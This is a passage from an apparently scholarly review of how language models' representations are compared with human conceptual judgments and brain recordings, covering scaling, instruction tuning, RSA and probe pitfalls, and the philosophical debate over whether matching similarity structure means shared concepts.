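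A result also has to hold across participants and recordings, and a high score on one test can't make up for a failure on another. Jia applied these rules to 146 combinations of models and brain data from three main datasets, and none passed any of the four tests.

The method can detect a match when there is one. It found an artificial signal that Jia had added to simulated data, and one dataset passed the second test when another recording replaced the language model. But in a different dataset, one person's brain activity failed that test when used to model another person's, so failing it is not specific to language models.

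Some of the control versions contained the same words in a different order. If brain scores mostly reflect the meanings of individual words, as Kauf and colleagues argue, such a control should do almost as well as the real model. Failing to beat it is therefore evidence against a match in sentence processing, but not in word meaning. Choosing the best of eight controls also makes the test harder, because noise alone usually makes the highest of eight scores higher than a typical one. But removing any one type of control did not lead to a full pass.

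More fundamentally, prediction hardly worked in this data. Only 35 of 414 comparisons had a positive correlation between predicted and recorded activity, whereas the studies above found small but reliable positive correlations. The failure may therefore come from the recordings and features used rather than the strict rules. Coverage was also narrow. One dataset provided 134 of the 146 final results, and no model had more than 1.7 billion parameters. Jia says the result applies only to the models and data in the study.

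### Language areas and concepts

Schrimpf and colleagues measured their brain scores in the brain's language areas, where even a perfect score might show little about concepts. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) summarises evidence that these areas respond when people read, listen or speak, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically or sort objects into categories. Some people who have lost almost all language after a stroke can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and use their knowledge of the world. Much of what a person knows about lions therefore seems not to depend on the language areas.

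Word meanings affect activity in the brain's language areas, so a match between a model's representations and that activity can reflect the meaning people retrieve when they read "lion". It can also reflect how common or long the word is, or that it is a noun. Static word vectors contain some of this information too, so their success in matching brain activity doesn't prove a match in meaning.

Recordings in several languages help to separate meaning from the form of words, because words such as "lion" and the Mandarin *shizi* share a meaning but not a spelling or sound. But Yang and colleagues compared which brain regions the model could predict in each language, and the same region might respond to different properties of the story in each. A stronger test is to fit a regression on speakers of one language and use it to predict the brain activity of people listening to another. Yang and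 colleagues cite a 2025 study by Andrea de Varda and colleagues in which this worked. A regression that captures a concept should also carry over from the word "lion" to a photograph of one, since people recognise a lion in either form.

Brain scores are also limited because they rely on regression, which, unlike RSA, does not compare similarities between concepts. A good brain score for "lion" therefore shows that a model's vectors contain information about the brain's response to the word, but not that the model and the brain organise animals in the same way.

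## Model size, training and agreement

Larger Llama 2 models gave more accurate maps when researchers probed them for places, and GPT-4's ratings of words matched people's better than GPT-3.5's did. Larger models often also have more training text, longer vectors and more training in following instructions, any of which could explain the better agreement, so agreement may not keep rising with size alone.

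### One test for 77 models

Studdiford and colleagues compared 77 open models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. They chose 128 THINGS objects, such as "banjo", "giraffe" and "waffle", that vary in familiarity, size and whether they are alive or artificial. They fitted vectors with 30 dimensions to each model's 35,000 answers and used Procrustes analysis to compare them with vectors from human choices. R², the share of variation in the human vectors that a model's vectors accounted for, ranged from 0.025 for GPT-J, an early model with 6 billion parameters, to 0.492 for Qwen2.5 14B Instruct.

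Larger models tended to agree more with people. The correlation between the number of parameters and R² was 0.45, so size accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in agreement between models. Agreement also correlated with the length of a model's vectors (0.54) and the amount of its training text (0.33).

The researchers then put all the factors into one regression, with a separate average for each model family, such as Llama or Qwen. Instruction tuning, further training that makes a pretrained model follow instructions and answer questions, was the strongest predictor of agreement (coefficient 0.13, standard error 0.024). Wider layers and a longer maximum prompt also predicted better agreement, but the number of parameters had no significant effect. Instruction tuning was also a strong predictor when the researchers repeated the study with 213 words for emotions.

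A correlation between model size and agreement can disappear in a regression that controls for instruction tuning if the larger models in the sample are more often tuned. Suppose tuned models score 0.40 on agreement and untuned ones 0.15, whatever their size. If one of four small models is tuned and three of four large ones are, the small models average 0.21 and the large ones 0.34. Size then correlates with agreement, although making any of these models larger would not change its score.

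Size can also lose its effect because the regression includes width. Outside its vocabulary, a transformer has roughly this many parameters:

parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

For GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, this gives 1.47 billion parameters, close to the actual 1.56 billion. Developers usually make a model larger partly by making it wider, and the regression counts the benefit as an effect of width. The result therefore doesn't rule out that building a larger model in the usual way affects agreement.

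Some of the data behind the regression may also be wrong. The paper's table of models lists OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B with the width of GPT-NeoX 20B, an older model from another organisation, and cites the GPT-NeoX paper.

### Better representations or better answers

The paper's full ranking includes several models both before and after instruction tuning.

| Model | R² before tuning | R² after tuning |
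| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.092 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.147 | 0.438 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.127 | 0.431 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.143 | 0.460 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.104 | 0.459 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.363 | 0.492 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.122 | 0.160 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.175 | 0.103 |

Tuning roughly tripled the scores of the three larger Gemma 3 models, while increasing model size from 4 to 27 billion parameters added only 0.02 to the tuned score. The smallest Gemma stayed below 0.1 with or without tuning, so size may matter up to a point.

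Instruction tuning may change how a model represents objects. Studdiford and colleagues found that tuned models' vectors placed objects of the same category closer together. But they derived these vectors from the models' answers, so a model that often fails to answer the question properly will also get a low score. Suppose a model makes the same choice as people on 80 percent of the questions it handles properly and guesses on the rest. If it handles only 40 percent properly, its overall agreement with people falls from 80 percent to 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62 percent, with no change in its knowledge of the objects.

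Difficulty with the prompt may explain some untuned models' low scores. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.104 before tuning, but its predecessor, Qwen2 7B, scored 0.294. The newer model is unlikely to have learned so much less about everyday objects, so it probably handled the prompt worse. The researchers gave untuned models the same instructions as the others and only added "Answer:" at the end. Falcon3 10B still reached 0.406 without tuning, so a model doesn't need tuning to do well on this task.

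Agreement also correlated with scores on IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions (0.68). But it correlated slightly more with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning and knowledge tasks (0.74), and scores on the two tests correlated only 0.44 with each other. The ability to follow instructions therefore probably doesn't fully explain agreement. Researchers could test this by giving untuned models several example questions, as Xu and colleagues did with definitions, or by comparing hidden states before and after tuning.

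A few developers publish their models at several stages of further training. Average R² rose from 0.27 to 0.33 after training on example answers, and to 0.37 after training on people's preferences between pairs of answers. It was 0.36 after a final stage that rewards correct answers to problems a program can check. These averages cover only three or four models. One of them also seems mislabelled, because the score for "base" Llama 3.1 8B is identical to the score for Tulu 3 8B in the full ranking, and Tulu 3 8B is a version of Llama that had already been through all these stages.

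### GPT-5.4 and fastText

A more capable model does not always agree more with people. Studdiford and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, the only closed model in their study. Several open models agreed more with people than GPT-5.4 did, although they scored much lower on BIG-Bench Hard. The static embeddings of fastText also agreed well with people, even though fastText is far smaller than any of the language models.

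The result for fastText is hard to compare with the others because its vectors come directly from the program rather than from answers to questions, which can be bad. Xu and colleagues found the opposite order when they predicted individual THINGS choices from vectors, with LLaMA 3 70B ahead of fastText. Studdiford and colleagues' score covers 128 objects from very different categories, such as food, animals and vehicles, so vectors that separate these categories well can score well overall.

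GPT-5.4 is among the newest closed models that researchers have compared with people in this way, though more capable ones have since appeared. Other studies have tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 for social associations. Researchers outside the companies can only prompt such models, so they can't tell whether GPT-5.4's lower score comes from its representations or from how it answers. They also can't compute a brain score for it in the usual way.

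### Growth and plateaus in brain scores

Measuring brain scores doesn't require models to answer questions, so misunderstood prompts can't affect the result. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) compared six sizes of OPT, an open model from Meta, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. It used fMRI recordings of three people who had each listened to 20 hours of podcasts. Brain scores rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, by 4.4 percent for each tenfold increase. The researchers put the total gain up to 30 billion parameters at about 15 percent, which would raise a correlation from 0.100 to 0.115.

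The two percentages don't quite match. Going from 125 million to 30 billion parameters is a 240-fold increase, or about 2.4 tenfold increases, which at 4.4 percent each would give only about 11 percent. The 4.4 percent may be an average that includes the two largest models, which did not improve on the 30-billion-parameter model. Either gain is small compared with the 122 percent rise in the score when the researchers fitted the regression to brain data from ten times as many stories.

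Antonello and colleagues think the scores stopped rising because the vectors became too long for the amount of brain data. Their regression used copies of each vector at four delays. The 30-billion-parameter model has vectors of 7,168 numbers, so the regression had 4 × 7,168 = 28,672 weights for each voxel, fewer than the 33,000 brain images. The next model has vectors of 9,216 numbers, so it needs 36,864 weights, more than the number of images. The plateau may therefore be due to the regression rather than the models.

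Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2024) found an even clearer relation with size in *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity*. They averaged the recordings of the 49 English speakers who had heard *The Little Prince* and tested 28 models with 124 million to 14.2 billion parameters, none of them instruction-tuned. In the most reliable quarter of the voxels, the correlation between brain score and the logarithm of size was 0.95. The larger the model, the more its match with the left half of the brain exceeded its match with the right, which fits the left half's greater role in language.

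Among the ten models with more than 3 billion parameters, size no longer significantly predicted the brain score (r = 0.30), but the ability to predict text (r = 0.86) and the score on a test of common sense (r = 0.83) still did. Size is only a rough guide to quality. OPT 13B, for example, performs worse on language tasks than Mistral 7B, a newer model about half its size. However, in the smaller datasets that Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed, models that predicted text better did not have higher brain scores, so the relation between text prediction and brain score may depend on the recordings.

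Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, also found a plateau at about 3 billion parameters. They compared untuned models of different sizes from three families, using brain recordings from nine people listening to stories. After division by the noise ceiling, the average brain scores of Qwen2.5 3B and 14B were nearly identical, and both were 0.07 higher than the 1.5B version's score. Most methods of compressing a model, such as storing its weights less precisely, left the score nearly unchanged, even when they made the model worse at handling syntax and discourse.

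*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no systematic gain in brain alignment between models of about 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. The study used brain recordings from 112 speakers of English, Chinese and French.

Oota and colleagues' study design may have made a plateau more likely. They gave the models at most 20 preceding words, so a larger model had little opportunity to use its better understanding of long texts. They also had only 3,737 brain images to fit the regression. With vectors of 5,120 numbers and four delays, the 14-billion-parameter model needs 20,480 weights per voxel, so the problem that Antonello and colleagues describe is much more severe here. A ridge penalty keeps such a regression usable but can't make up for the shortage of data.

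Instruction tuning has had a much smaller effect on brain scores than on prompted judgments. López-Cardona and colleagues describe two studies. In one, by Khai Loong Aw and colleagues, tuning raised the brain scores of 25 models by 6 percent on average. The other found no significant benefit after controlling for model size. We might expect a larger increase if tuning greatly changed what models represent, so the small effect is some evidence that tuned models do better on triplets partly because they are better at answering the questions. This evidence is not conclusive, because tuning could also give existing information more weight in the vectors. Procrustes analysis would detect such a change, but a regression that scales each direction freely might not.

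### Longer vectors without training

A larger model's longer vectors give the regression more numbers to work with, which can raise the brain score even if the model has learned nothing. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, controlled for this with Pythia, a family of open models whose developers also published the untrained versions. Each untrained model has the same structure and width as the trained one but random weights, so the contribution of training is

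gain = r(trained) − r(untrained)

where r is the correlation between predicted and measured data. Suppose a small model scores 0.10 with training and 0.04 without, and a large one scores 0.13 and 0.11. The large model has the higher score, but training contributed only 0.02 to it, compared with 0.06 for the small one.

The real data showed a similar pattern. Lin and colleagues used two sets of fMRI recordings and three sets of reading times. They tested vectors from four depths in each model against each dataset, which gave 20 tests. Scores generally rose with size for both trained and untrained models, except on one of the fMRI datasets. The gain from training fell significantly with size in 14 of the 20 tests, and on three of the five datasets it dropped to zero at a few billion parameters. The researchers conclude that language models may differ substantially from people in how they process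 sentences, and that the difference grows with size.

The results support the weaker conclusion that a rising brain score is not by itself evidence of growing similarity. An untrained model is a demanding baseline because even random vectors can identify words. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier gave every word its own fixed random vector and found brain scores above zero, with higher scores for vectors of 1,024 numbers than for vectors of 300. When the same words occur in the stories used to train and test the regression, longer random vectors make it easier for the regression to learn the brain's response to each word. Training the language model may then add little to the score, even if the trained vectors contain much more about what the words mean. Samuel Nastase suggests testing on words that never occur in the regression's training stories, which would remove this advantage of random vectors.

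The Pereira data, one of the two sets of fMRI recordings, also has the problem of neighbouring sentences, because Lin and colleagues divided it using the 2021 procedure by Schrimpf and colleagues. An untrained model can benefit from this problem too. Lin and colleagues did not use that procedure for their other datasets, and the gain from training fell on those as well.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, instead used the same number of predictors for every model. They selected the 128 entries of each model's hidden states that responded most differently to sentences and strings of nonsense words, much as neuroscientists locate a person's language areas. With this control, size did not reliably predict the brain score of eight Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Unlike Lin and colleagues, they found no general decline with size.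 The 128 entries may leave out much of what a large model represents, although the results were similar when they chose a different number.

### When training stops helping

AlKhamissi and colleagues also followed the Pythia models through training. They used 34 saved versions of each model to predict five sets of brain recordings, and tested the predictions on whole stories or topics they had held out. Accuracy peaked after the models had processed about 2 to 8 billion tokens, then levelled off or fell, although training continued to about 300 billion.

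The models' knowledge of grammar followed a similar course. On tests that require a model to prefer a correct sentence over an incorrect one, such as "the cats sleep" over "the cats sleeps", most of the improvement came in the first 4 billion tokens of training. World knowledge and reasoning developed later and continued to improve after the brain scores had stopped rising. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the brain's language areas mainly represent the formal structure of language.

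This conclusion depends on two curves that level off at about the same time, and any ability a model learns early would show a similar correlation. It also conflicts with evidence from Kauf and colleagues that brain scores depend more on the meanings of words than on syntax. A model probably learns many common word meanings early too, so the timing alone can't separate the two explanations.

Agreement about concepts can keep rising after the plateau in the language areas, because much of what people know about the world doesn't seem to depend on these areas. Prompted judgments may improve for longer. In the study by Studdiford and colleagues, the R² of Instella 3B, an open model from AMD, rose from 0.106 after the first stage of pretraining to 0.241 at the end of pretraining. Some of that increase may again come from the model getting better at answering the questions.

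People also learn language from far fewer words than large models do. López-Cardona and colleagues cite a study in which Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues trained models on 100 million words, an amount the researchers consider realistic for a child's development. These models had almost the same brain scores as models trained on billions of words.

### Larger models and reading times

Larger models can be worse at predicting reading times even without a control for width. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, predicted how long people spent on each word from its surprisal, which is higher when a model gives the word a lower probability. People usually read unexpected words more slowly, so surprisal should help predict reading times.

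The 17 models came from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families and had 124 million to 66 billion parameters. In one dataset, 181 people read stories one word at a time, and in the other, an eye tracker recorded ten people reading newspaper editorials. The researchers first predicted reading times from simple features, such as a word's length and position, then measured how much adding each model's surprisal improved the fit. In all three families and both datasets, the smallest model improved the fit most, and the improvement shrank with each larger model.

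Larger models seem to overestimate how predictable some words are to human readers. Suppose a small model gives a politician's surname a probability of 0.02 in a sentence (a surprisal of 3.9) and a large one gives it 0.5 (a surprisal of 0.69). Readers who don't know the politician well will slow down at the name, as the small model predicts. Oh and Schuler found that reading times for names, nouns and adjectives were generally longer than the models predicted, and that this error grew with model size. They attribute the error to the huge amounts of text from which large models learn facts and memorise phrases.

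Further experiments support this explanation. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh (2023) compared models with different sizes and amounts of training, and found that most predicted reading times best after about two billion training tokens. With further training, their next-word predictions became less like people's. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that brain scores stopped rising at a similar point, although brain scores are calculated from hidden states and Oh's results from surprisal.

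According to Lin and colleagues, Lin and Schuler (2026) found that surprisal from larger models also predicts fMRI recordings less well. Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) calculated surprisal from the middle layers of models instead of the final output, and found that it fitted human data better. A large model may therefore still compute more human-like expectations before its final prediction.

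The decline also depends on using surprisal, which summarizes a model's response to each word in a single number. When Lin and colleagues used whole vectors from trained models instead, larger models predicted reading times significantly better in two of the three datasets. The comparison with untrained models suggests that much of this improvement came from the vectors being longer.

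## What a correlation leaves undecided

Longer vectors can raise a brain score even when the model is untrained, and shuffling brain data can let a regression predict a test sentence from its neighbours in the training set. Both problems come from fitting regressions to brain recordings. Several others affect almost every comparison between models and people, including simple correlations of ratings.

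### Scores that rest on broad categories

Three animals and three tools form 15 pairs, 6 within a category and 9 between categories. Suppose people and a model both rank the six within-category pairs as more similar than the other nine, but their rankings are otherwise unrelated. For k pairs in unrelated orders, the squared rank differences add up to k(k² − 1)/6 on average. That is 35 for the six pairs and 120 for the nine, so the expected Spearman correlation is

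ρ = 1 − 6 × (35 + 120) / (15 × 224) = 0.72

The model gets this score by agreeing with people only about which things are animals and which are tools. For larger sets, the expected correlation is about 3p(1 − p), where p is the share of pairs in which both items belong to the same category. It would be 0.75 for the 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians that Suresh and colleagues used, but only about 0.16 for 18 equal categories, unless the categories also fall into larger groups such as living and nonliving.

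The usual shuffling test doesn't detect this problem. Shuffling all the labels breaks up the categories too, so with enough items, a model that has only the categories right will pass easily. Researchers can instead compute a separate correlation for each category, or shuffle labels only within categories, which makes 0.72 the level expected by chance in the example.

Bollepally and colleagues reported a correlation for each of their six kinds of sentence. GPT-4's ranged from about 0.50 to 0.85, so its overall correlation of 0.63 doesn't depend on telling the kinds apart. Llama 3.2's overall correlation was 0.49, but its correlations within each kind were no higher than about 0.35, which is the pattern category inflation would produce.

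Categories can also produce a match with brain recordings. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, trained image networks to sort pictures into six categories, such as human faces and animal bodies. They added one pixel to each picture, and its position indicated the category. The pixels for living things were close together, and among those, the pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. The networks relied so heavily on the pixel that they failed without it. Yet the similarities between pictures in their hidden layers matched those in human visual cortex as well as a normal network's did. The match was significantly lower when the pixel positions were random.

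### Different features with the same similarities

Two systems can also agree because the features they use happen to vary together. Suppose one arranges animals only by weight and another only by lifespan, with these rough figures:

| Animal | Weight (kg) | Lifespan (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mouse | 0.02 | 2 |
| Sheep | 80 | 12 |
| Horse | 500 | 28 |
| Elephant | 4,000 | 65 |

Both measures put the six pairs of animals in the same order, with the mouse and the sheep closest, followed by the sheep and the horse. The RSA correlation is therefore 1, although the two systems have no feature in common. Adding a macaw, which weighs about 1 kg and can live for 60 years, lowers the correlation to 0.03.

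Dujmović and colleagues call these the "mimic effect" and the "modulation effect". In another experiment, they placed the pixels so that the distances between them followed the similarities in a normal network. The pixel network's RSA score with the normal network then came close to the noise ceiling. They built these coincidences into the pictures deliberately, and say they can't tell whether similar ones explain published results. None of their networks was a language model, but natural sets of words contain many correlated properties, such as size and danger in animals, so the problem could easily occur with language models too.

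Researchers can guard against it by choosing items, such as the macaw, for which the possible features conflict. They can also look for the features behind a table of similarities. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) describes a way to split such a table into a few dimensions without negative values, much as researchers did with the THINGS choices. If people's main dimension is danger and the model's is size, a high correlation between the tables is weaker evidence that the two agree.

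### Different measures with different rankings

The choice of measure can decide which of two models looks more human. In the colour study by Kawakita and colleagues, RSA showed CIELAB distances agreeing with people better than GPT-3.5's ratings did, but the distances did worse than the ratings when an algorithm had to match the colours without labels.

*Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that different similarity measures pick out different mechanisms in networks and brains, and that nothing determines which of these mechanisms matter for recognising objects. For concepts, the research question can often settle which measure to use, because RSA suits claims about how much weight a distinction has, while regression suits claims about what information is present. Researchers should choose the measure before they see the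 scores.

A low score is also ambiguous. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studied simple linear networks, some of which computed exactly the same function. When the networks could use any weights that gave the right output, the RSA correlation between them fluctuated unpredictably as their weights drifted. The correlation was stable only when an extra constraint left just one possible table of similarities.

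*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* similarly found that networks with dissimilar representations often performed equally well. But in its tests, near-perfect similarity of representations did imply similar performance. The pixel experiments don't necessarily contradict this, because both networks classified the test pictures correctly when the pixel was present and behaved differently only on pictures without it. A high similarity score may therefore be good evidence only about the items in the test.

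### Information that a model may not use

A linear probe has a further weakness, which is that the probe itself may have learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech, using one of 45 tags, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat", for example, might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

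selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large neural network can also learn nearly any random assignment of tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The control can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second than on the first (31.4 versus 26.0 points).

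*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on random tags comes only from the probe. Its probe reached 74 percent accuracy on these tags and so looked unselective, although another test had rated it the most selective of the probes compared. Hidden states usually identify the word, so they already provide part of what the probe needs to memorise the word's random tag.

In most studies of concepts, each word occurs only once, so a probe can't succeed on a held-out word by remembering its label. The greater risk is that the probe detects only a broad category. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem in hidden states from a model's written reasoning, where a state's position in the chain partly predicts its label. The researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position.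 All 50 main probes did better with the real labels, so they detected more than position. For maps, researchers could shuffle the coordinates of towns within each country. A probe that detects only the country would do about as well as before.

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a model's hidden states represent a property:

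- Information: a probe can predict the property from hidden states that it did not see in training.
- Use: if we reduce this information and change nothing else, the model does worse at the task.
- Misrepresentation: a hidden state can indicate the wrong value of the property, which typically leads to a worse answer.

Suppose BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. This may be because its hidden states represent "waltzes" as a verb. If so, editing those states to represent the word as a noun should make BERT accept the sentence.

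The criterion of use is hard to test, because a single hidden state contains information about many properties and a change meant for one can damage others. Harding also requires the change to reduce the information that every plausible probe can recover, since we don't know how the rest of the model reads the hidden state. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction is not a test of necessity. If a newly trained probe can still find the property afterwards, the model may be able to find it too. Researchers also need to compare the change with changes of equal size in random directions. Kozlowski and Boutyline's steering of "piano" tested whether the model uses the information, while most of the comparisons with people tested only whether the information is present.

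*Representation in large language models* objects that Harding's criteria tie representation to one task at a time, which makes explanations less general, and that the possibility of misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. Errors are still useful for measuring agreement. Several models mistakenly placed Reno northeast of San Diego, as people do. If researchers found the same error in the hidden states, and moving Reno west in those states corrected the answer, that would be much better evidence of a human-like map than a high R².

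### Features with little weight in the vectors

A model can also depend on a feature that hardly affects the similarities between its vectors. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Each network had to report two features of a list. The easy one was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned both features perfectly, and the two features had the same role in the output.

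*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on what this means for neuroscience, reports that the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variation in the last hidden layer and the hard one about 5 percent. Each feature contributes to the average squared distance between two items in proportion to its share of the variation, so the easy feature counted about ten times as much. RSA therefore made these networks look very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature, and very different from those trained only on the hard one.

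Networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first account for more of the variation in their representations. Training on the hard feature first narrowed this gap but did not close it. Networks can also compute hard features in several ways that produce different similarities, so even networks trained on the same hard task did not have particularly similar representations.

These tasks were artificial, but Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in transformers. Some combinations of task and training reversed the biases. The results limit what we can learn about conceptual structure from RSA, because a distinction may have more or less weight in a model's vectors than in its judgments. Mistral 7B's vectors, for example, vary little with colour, but the model might still use colour when a question requires it. Comparing the similarities between a model's hidden states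 with its prompted judgments would help show whether the two weights differ.

The noise ceiling can mislead for the same reason. In one comparison, networks trained on several easy tasks matched networks trained on several hard tasks better than the hard-task networks matched each other, even though the easy-task networks couldn't do the hard tasks. Similarly, a language model could predict one person's brain activity as well as another person's recordings do and still lack something both people compute.

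### Published norms in the training text

Many sets of norms and ratings are free to download, so a model may have learned people's answers directly. GPT-4 could rate "bear" as large because its training data included a table with that rating, and this would look like agreement with people about the size of bears.

Results from older vectors show that a good deal of agreement is possible without copying. GloVe's vectors agreed moderately well with ratings that Grand and colleagues collected later, and DeConf predicted the THINGS choices, which are also newer than its vectors, almost as well as LLaMA 3 70B did. Copying is a more serious possibility for the high scores of recent prompted models.

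New data are the best protection against memorised answers. Bollepally and colleagues collected their own ratings, so GPT-4's agreement can't come from having been trained on them. But most of the sentences came from the internet, where GPT-4 could have learned what "this food is gas" means and how people react to it. Patel and Pavlick's rotated colour codes were a stricter test because they were unlikely to appear on any web page, and GPT-3 still did about as well on them as on the originals.

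A model may do worse on new items because it memorised the old ones, or because the new items or their answers are less common in text. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. Its accuracy was 97 percent when the answer was 30 and 17 percent when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. New items and their correct answers should therefore be about as common as the old ones.

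### Averages over people

Averaging people's ratings removes noise, which raises a model's score. Suppose any two people's ratings correlate at c, and the model's ratings correlate at r with each person's. Its correlation with the average of n people is then

r(average) = r / √[ (1 + (n − 1)c) / n ]

If the correlation between two people (c) is 0.25 and the model's correlation with each person (r) is 0.40, the same model's correlation with the average of 20 people is 0.75. The model's correlation with each person is higher than the correlation between two people because a model trained on text by many writers may itself resemble an average. This could explain why GPT-4 agreed with individual people about valence more than they agreed with each other.

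A group's average judgements may also match those of no one in the group. For example, half of a group might judge objects only by colour and the other half only by shape. If the two properties are unrelated and vary equally, a model that gives them equal weight has a correlation of 1 with the group's average but only 0.71 with each member. The THINGS data contain tentative evidence of stable differences of this kind between people.

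Many studies can't compare a model with individual people, because no participant judged all the items. In Bollepally and colleagues' study, each student rated about 32 of the 240 sentences, so a full table of human similarities exists only for the group. A better design would have some people judge every item, then compare the model with each person and each person with the others. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* provides tests that treat both the people and the items as samples, so that a result can generalise to new people and new items.

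The people whose responses are averaged are also often English speakers, and in the sentence study they were undergraduates with an average age of about 19. This may matter little for tools and reptiles, where Belgian property lists closely matched American similarity judgments. It matters more for colours, since Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and probably for slang and social associations. A claim about human concepts in general needs data from several languages and more varied groups.

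### Controls for a strong claim

A strong claim that a model shares people's conceptual structure in some domain should meet these conditions:

- The model agrees with people within categories, by more than a baseline that contains only the categories.
- The agreement holds for new items on which rival features make different predictions.
- It holds for more than one task and for measures chosen in advance.
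- Changing the relevant part of the hidden states changes the model's answers as predicted, and by more than random changes of the same size.
- The human answers were not public when the model was trained.
- The model resembles individual people about as well as they resemble each other, in more than one language.

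## Whether matching structure means shared concepts

A model that met all these conditions might still not share people's concepts, because philosophers disagree about what sharing a concept requires. They debated much of this in the 1990s, when the neural networks in question were far smaller than today's language models.

### Similar positions as similar meanings

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in the space of a neural network's possible states, and that two concepts have similar meanings if their positions are close. One of his examples was a space for faces, with dimensions for properties such as nose width. On this view, people who know different things about lions can still mean something similar by "lion", even if they never mean exactly the same thing.

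Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that we can compare positions only within the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same thing. Churchland's proposal would then depend on the sameness of meaning it was supposed to replace. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), they describe two people thinking about Nebraska. One believes it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. Their spaces have different dimensions, and the proposal doesn't determine how similar their concepts are.

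Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that two networks represent things in the same way if the distances among their states match, even if their dimensions don't. They measured the match with what is essentially representational similarity analysis (RSA), ten years before neuroscientists gave it that name.

They tested the idea on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Some networks received measurements of light at different wavelengths, in one of three numerical codes. Others received only the sample's number in the list, which still contained some information because the list was ordered by colour. The researchers then compared the networks' hidden units, which lie between input and output.

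| Networks compared | Correlation of distances |
| --- | --- |
| Same input code, different random starts | above 0.87 |
| Different codes for the light measurements | above 0.8 |
| Same input, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.93 on average |
| Light measurements and list numbers (second experiment) | about 0.3 |

In the second experiment, distances between hidden-unit activations correlated only 0.23 with distances between the light measurements, so the hidden units were not just copying the input. But two of the three codes for light had almost identical distances, and all the networks had learned the same five labels, which can produce a high correlation by itself. The hardest comparison, between networks with different inputs, gave a correlation of only 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training.

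Fodor and Lepore object that a dimension in these networks is the activity of one unit, whereas a dimension in Churchland's theory is a property such as hardness. Two brains could therefore be in similar states without those states having similar meanings. They also imagine two people who agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of whom thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. They argue that agreeing on those three properties doesn't make the two people's concepts of a rock similar.

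The rock example works against Churchland's suggestion to compare only the dimensions that two spaces share. It is weaker against Laakso and Cottrell's method, because someone who thinks rocks are alive would place them closer to turtles, which would lower the correlation. The objection about units and meanings is harder to answer.

### What structure leaves open

The mathematician Max Newman had raised a more general problem in 1928, when he objected to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the external world. Any collection with enough members can have any structure if we are free to choose the relation. For example, we can call four coins lion, tiger, hammer and saw, and define a relation that holds between the lion and tiger coins and between the hammer and saw coins, but between no others. The coins then have the same structure as the concepts, although they have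 nothing to do with animals or tools.

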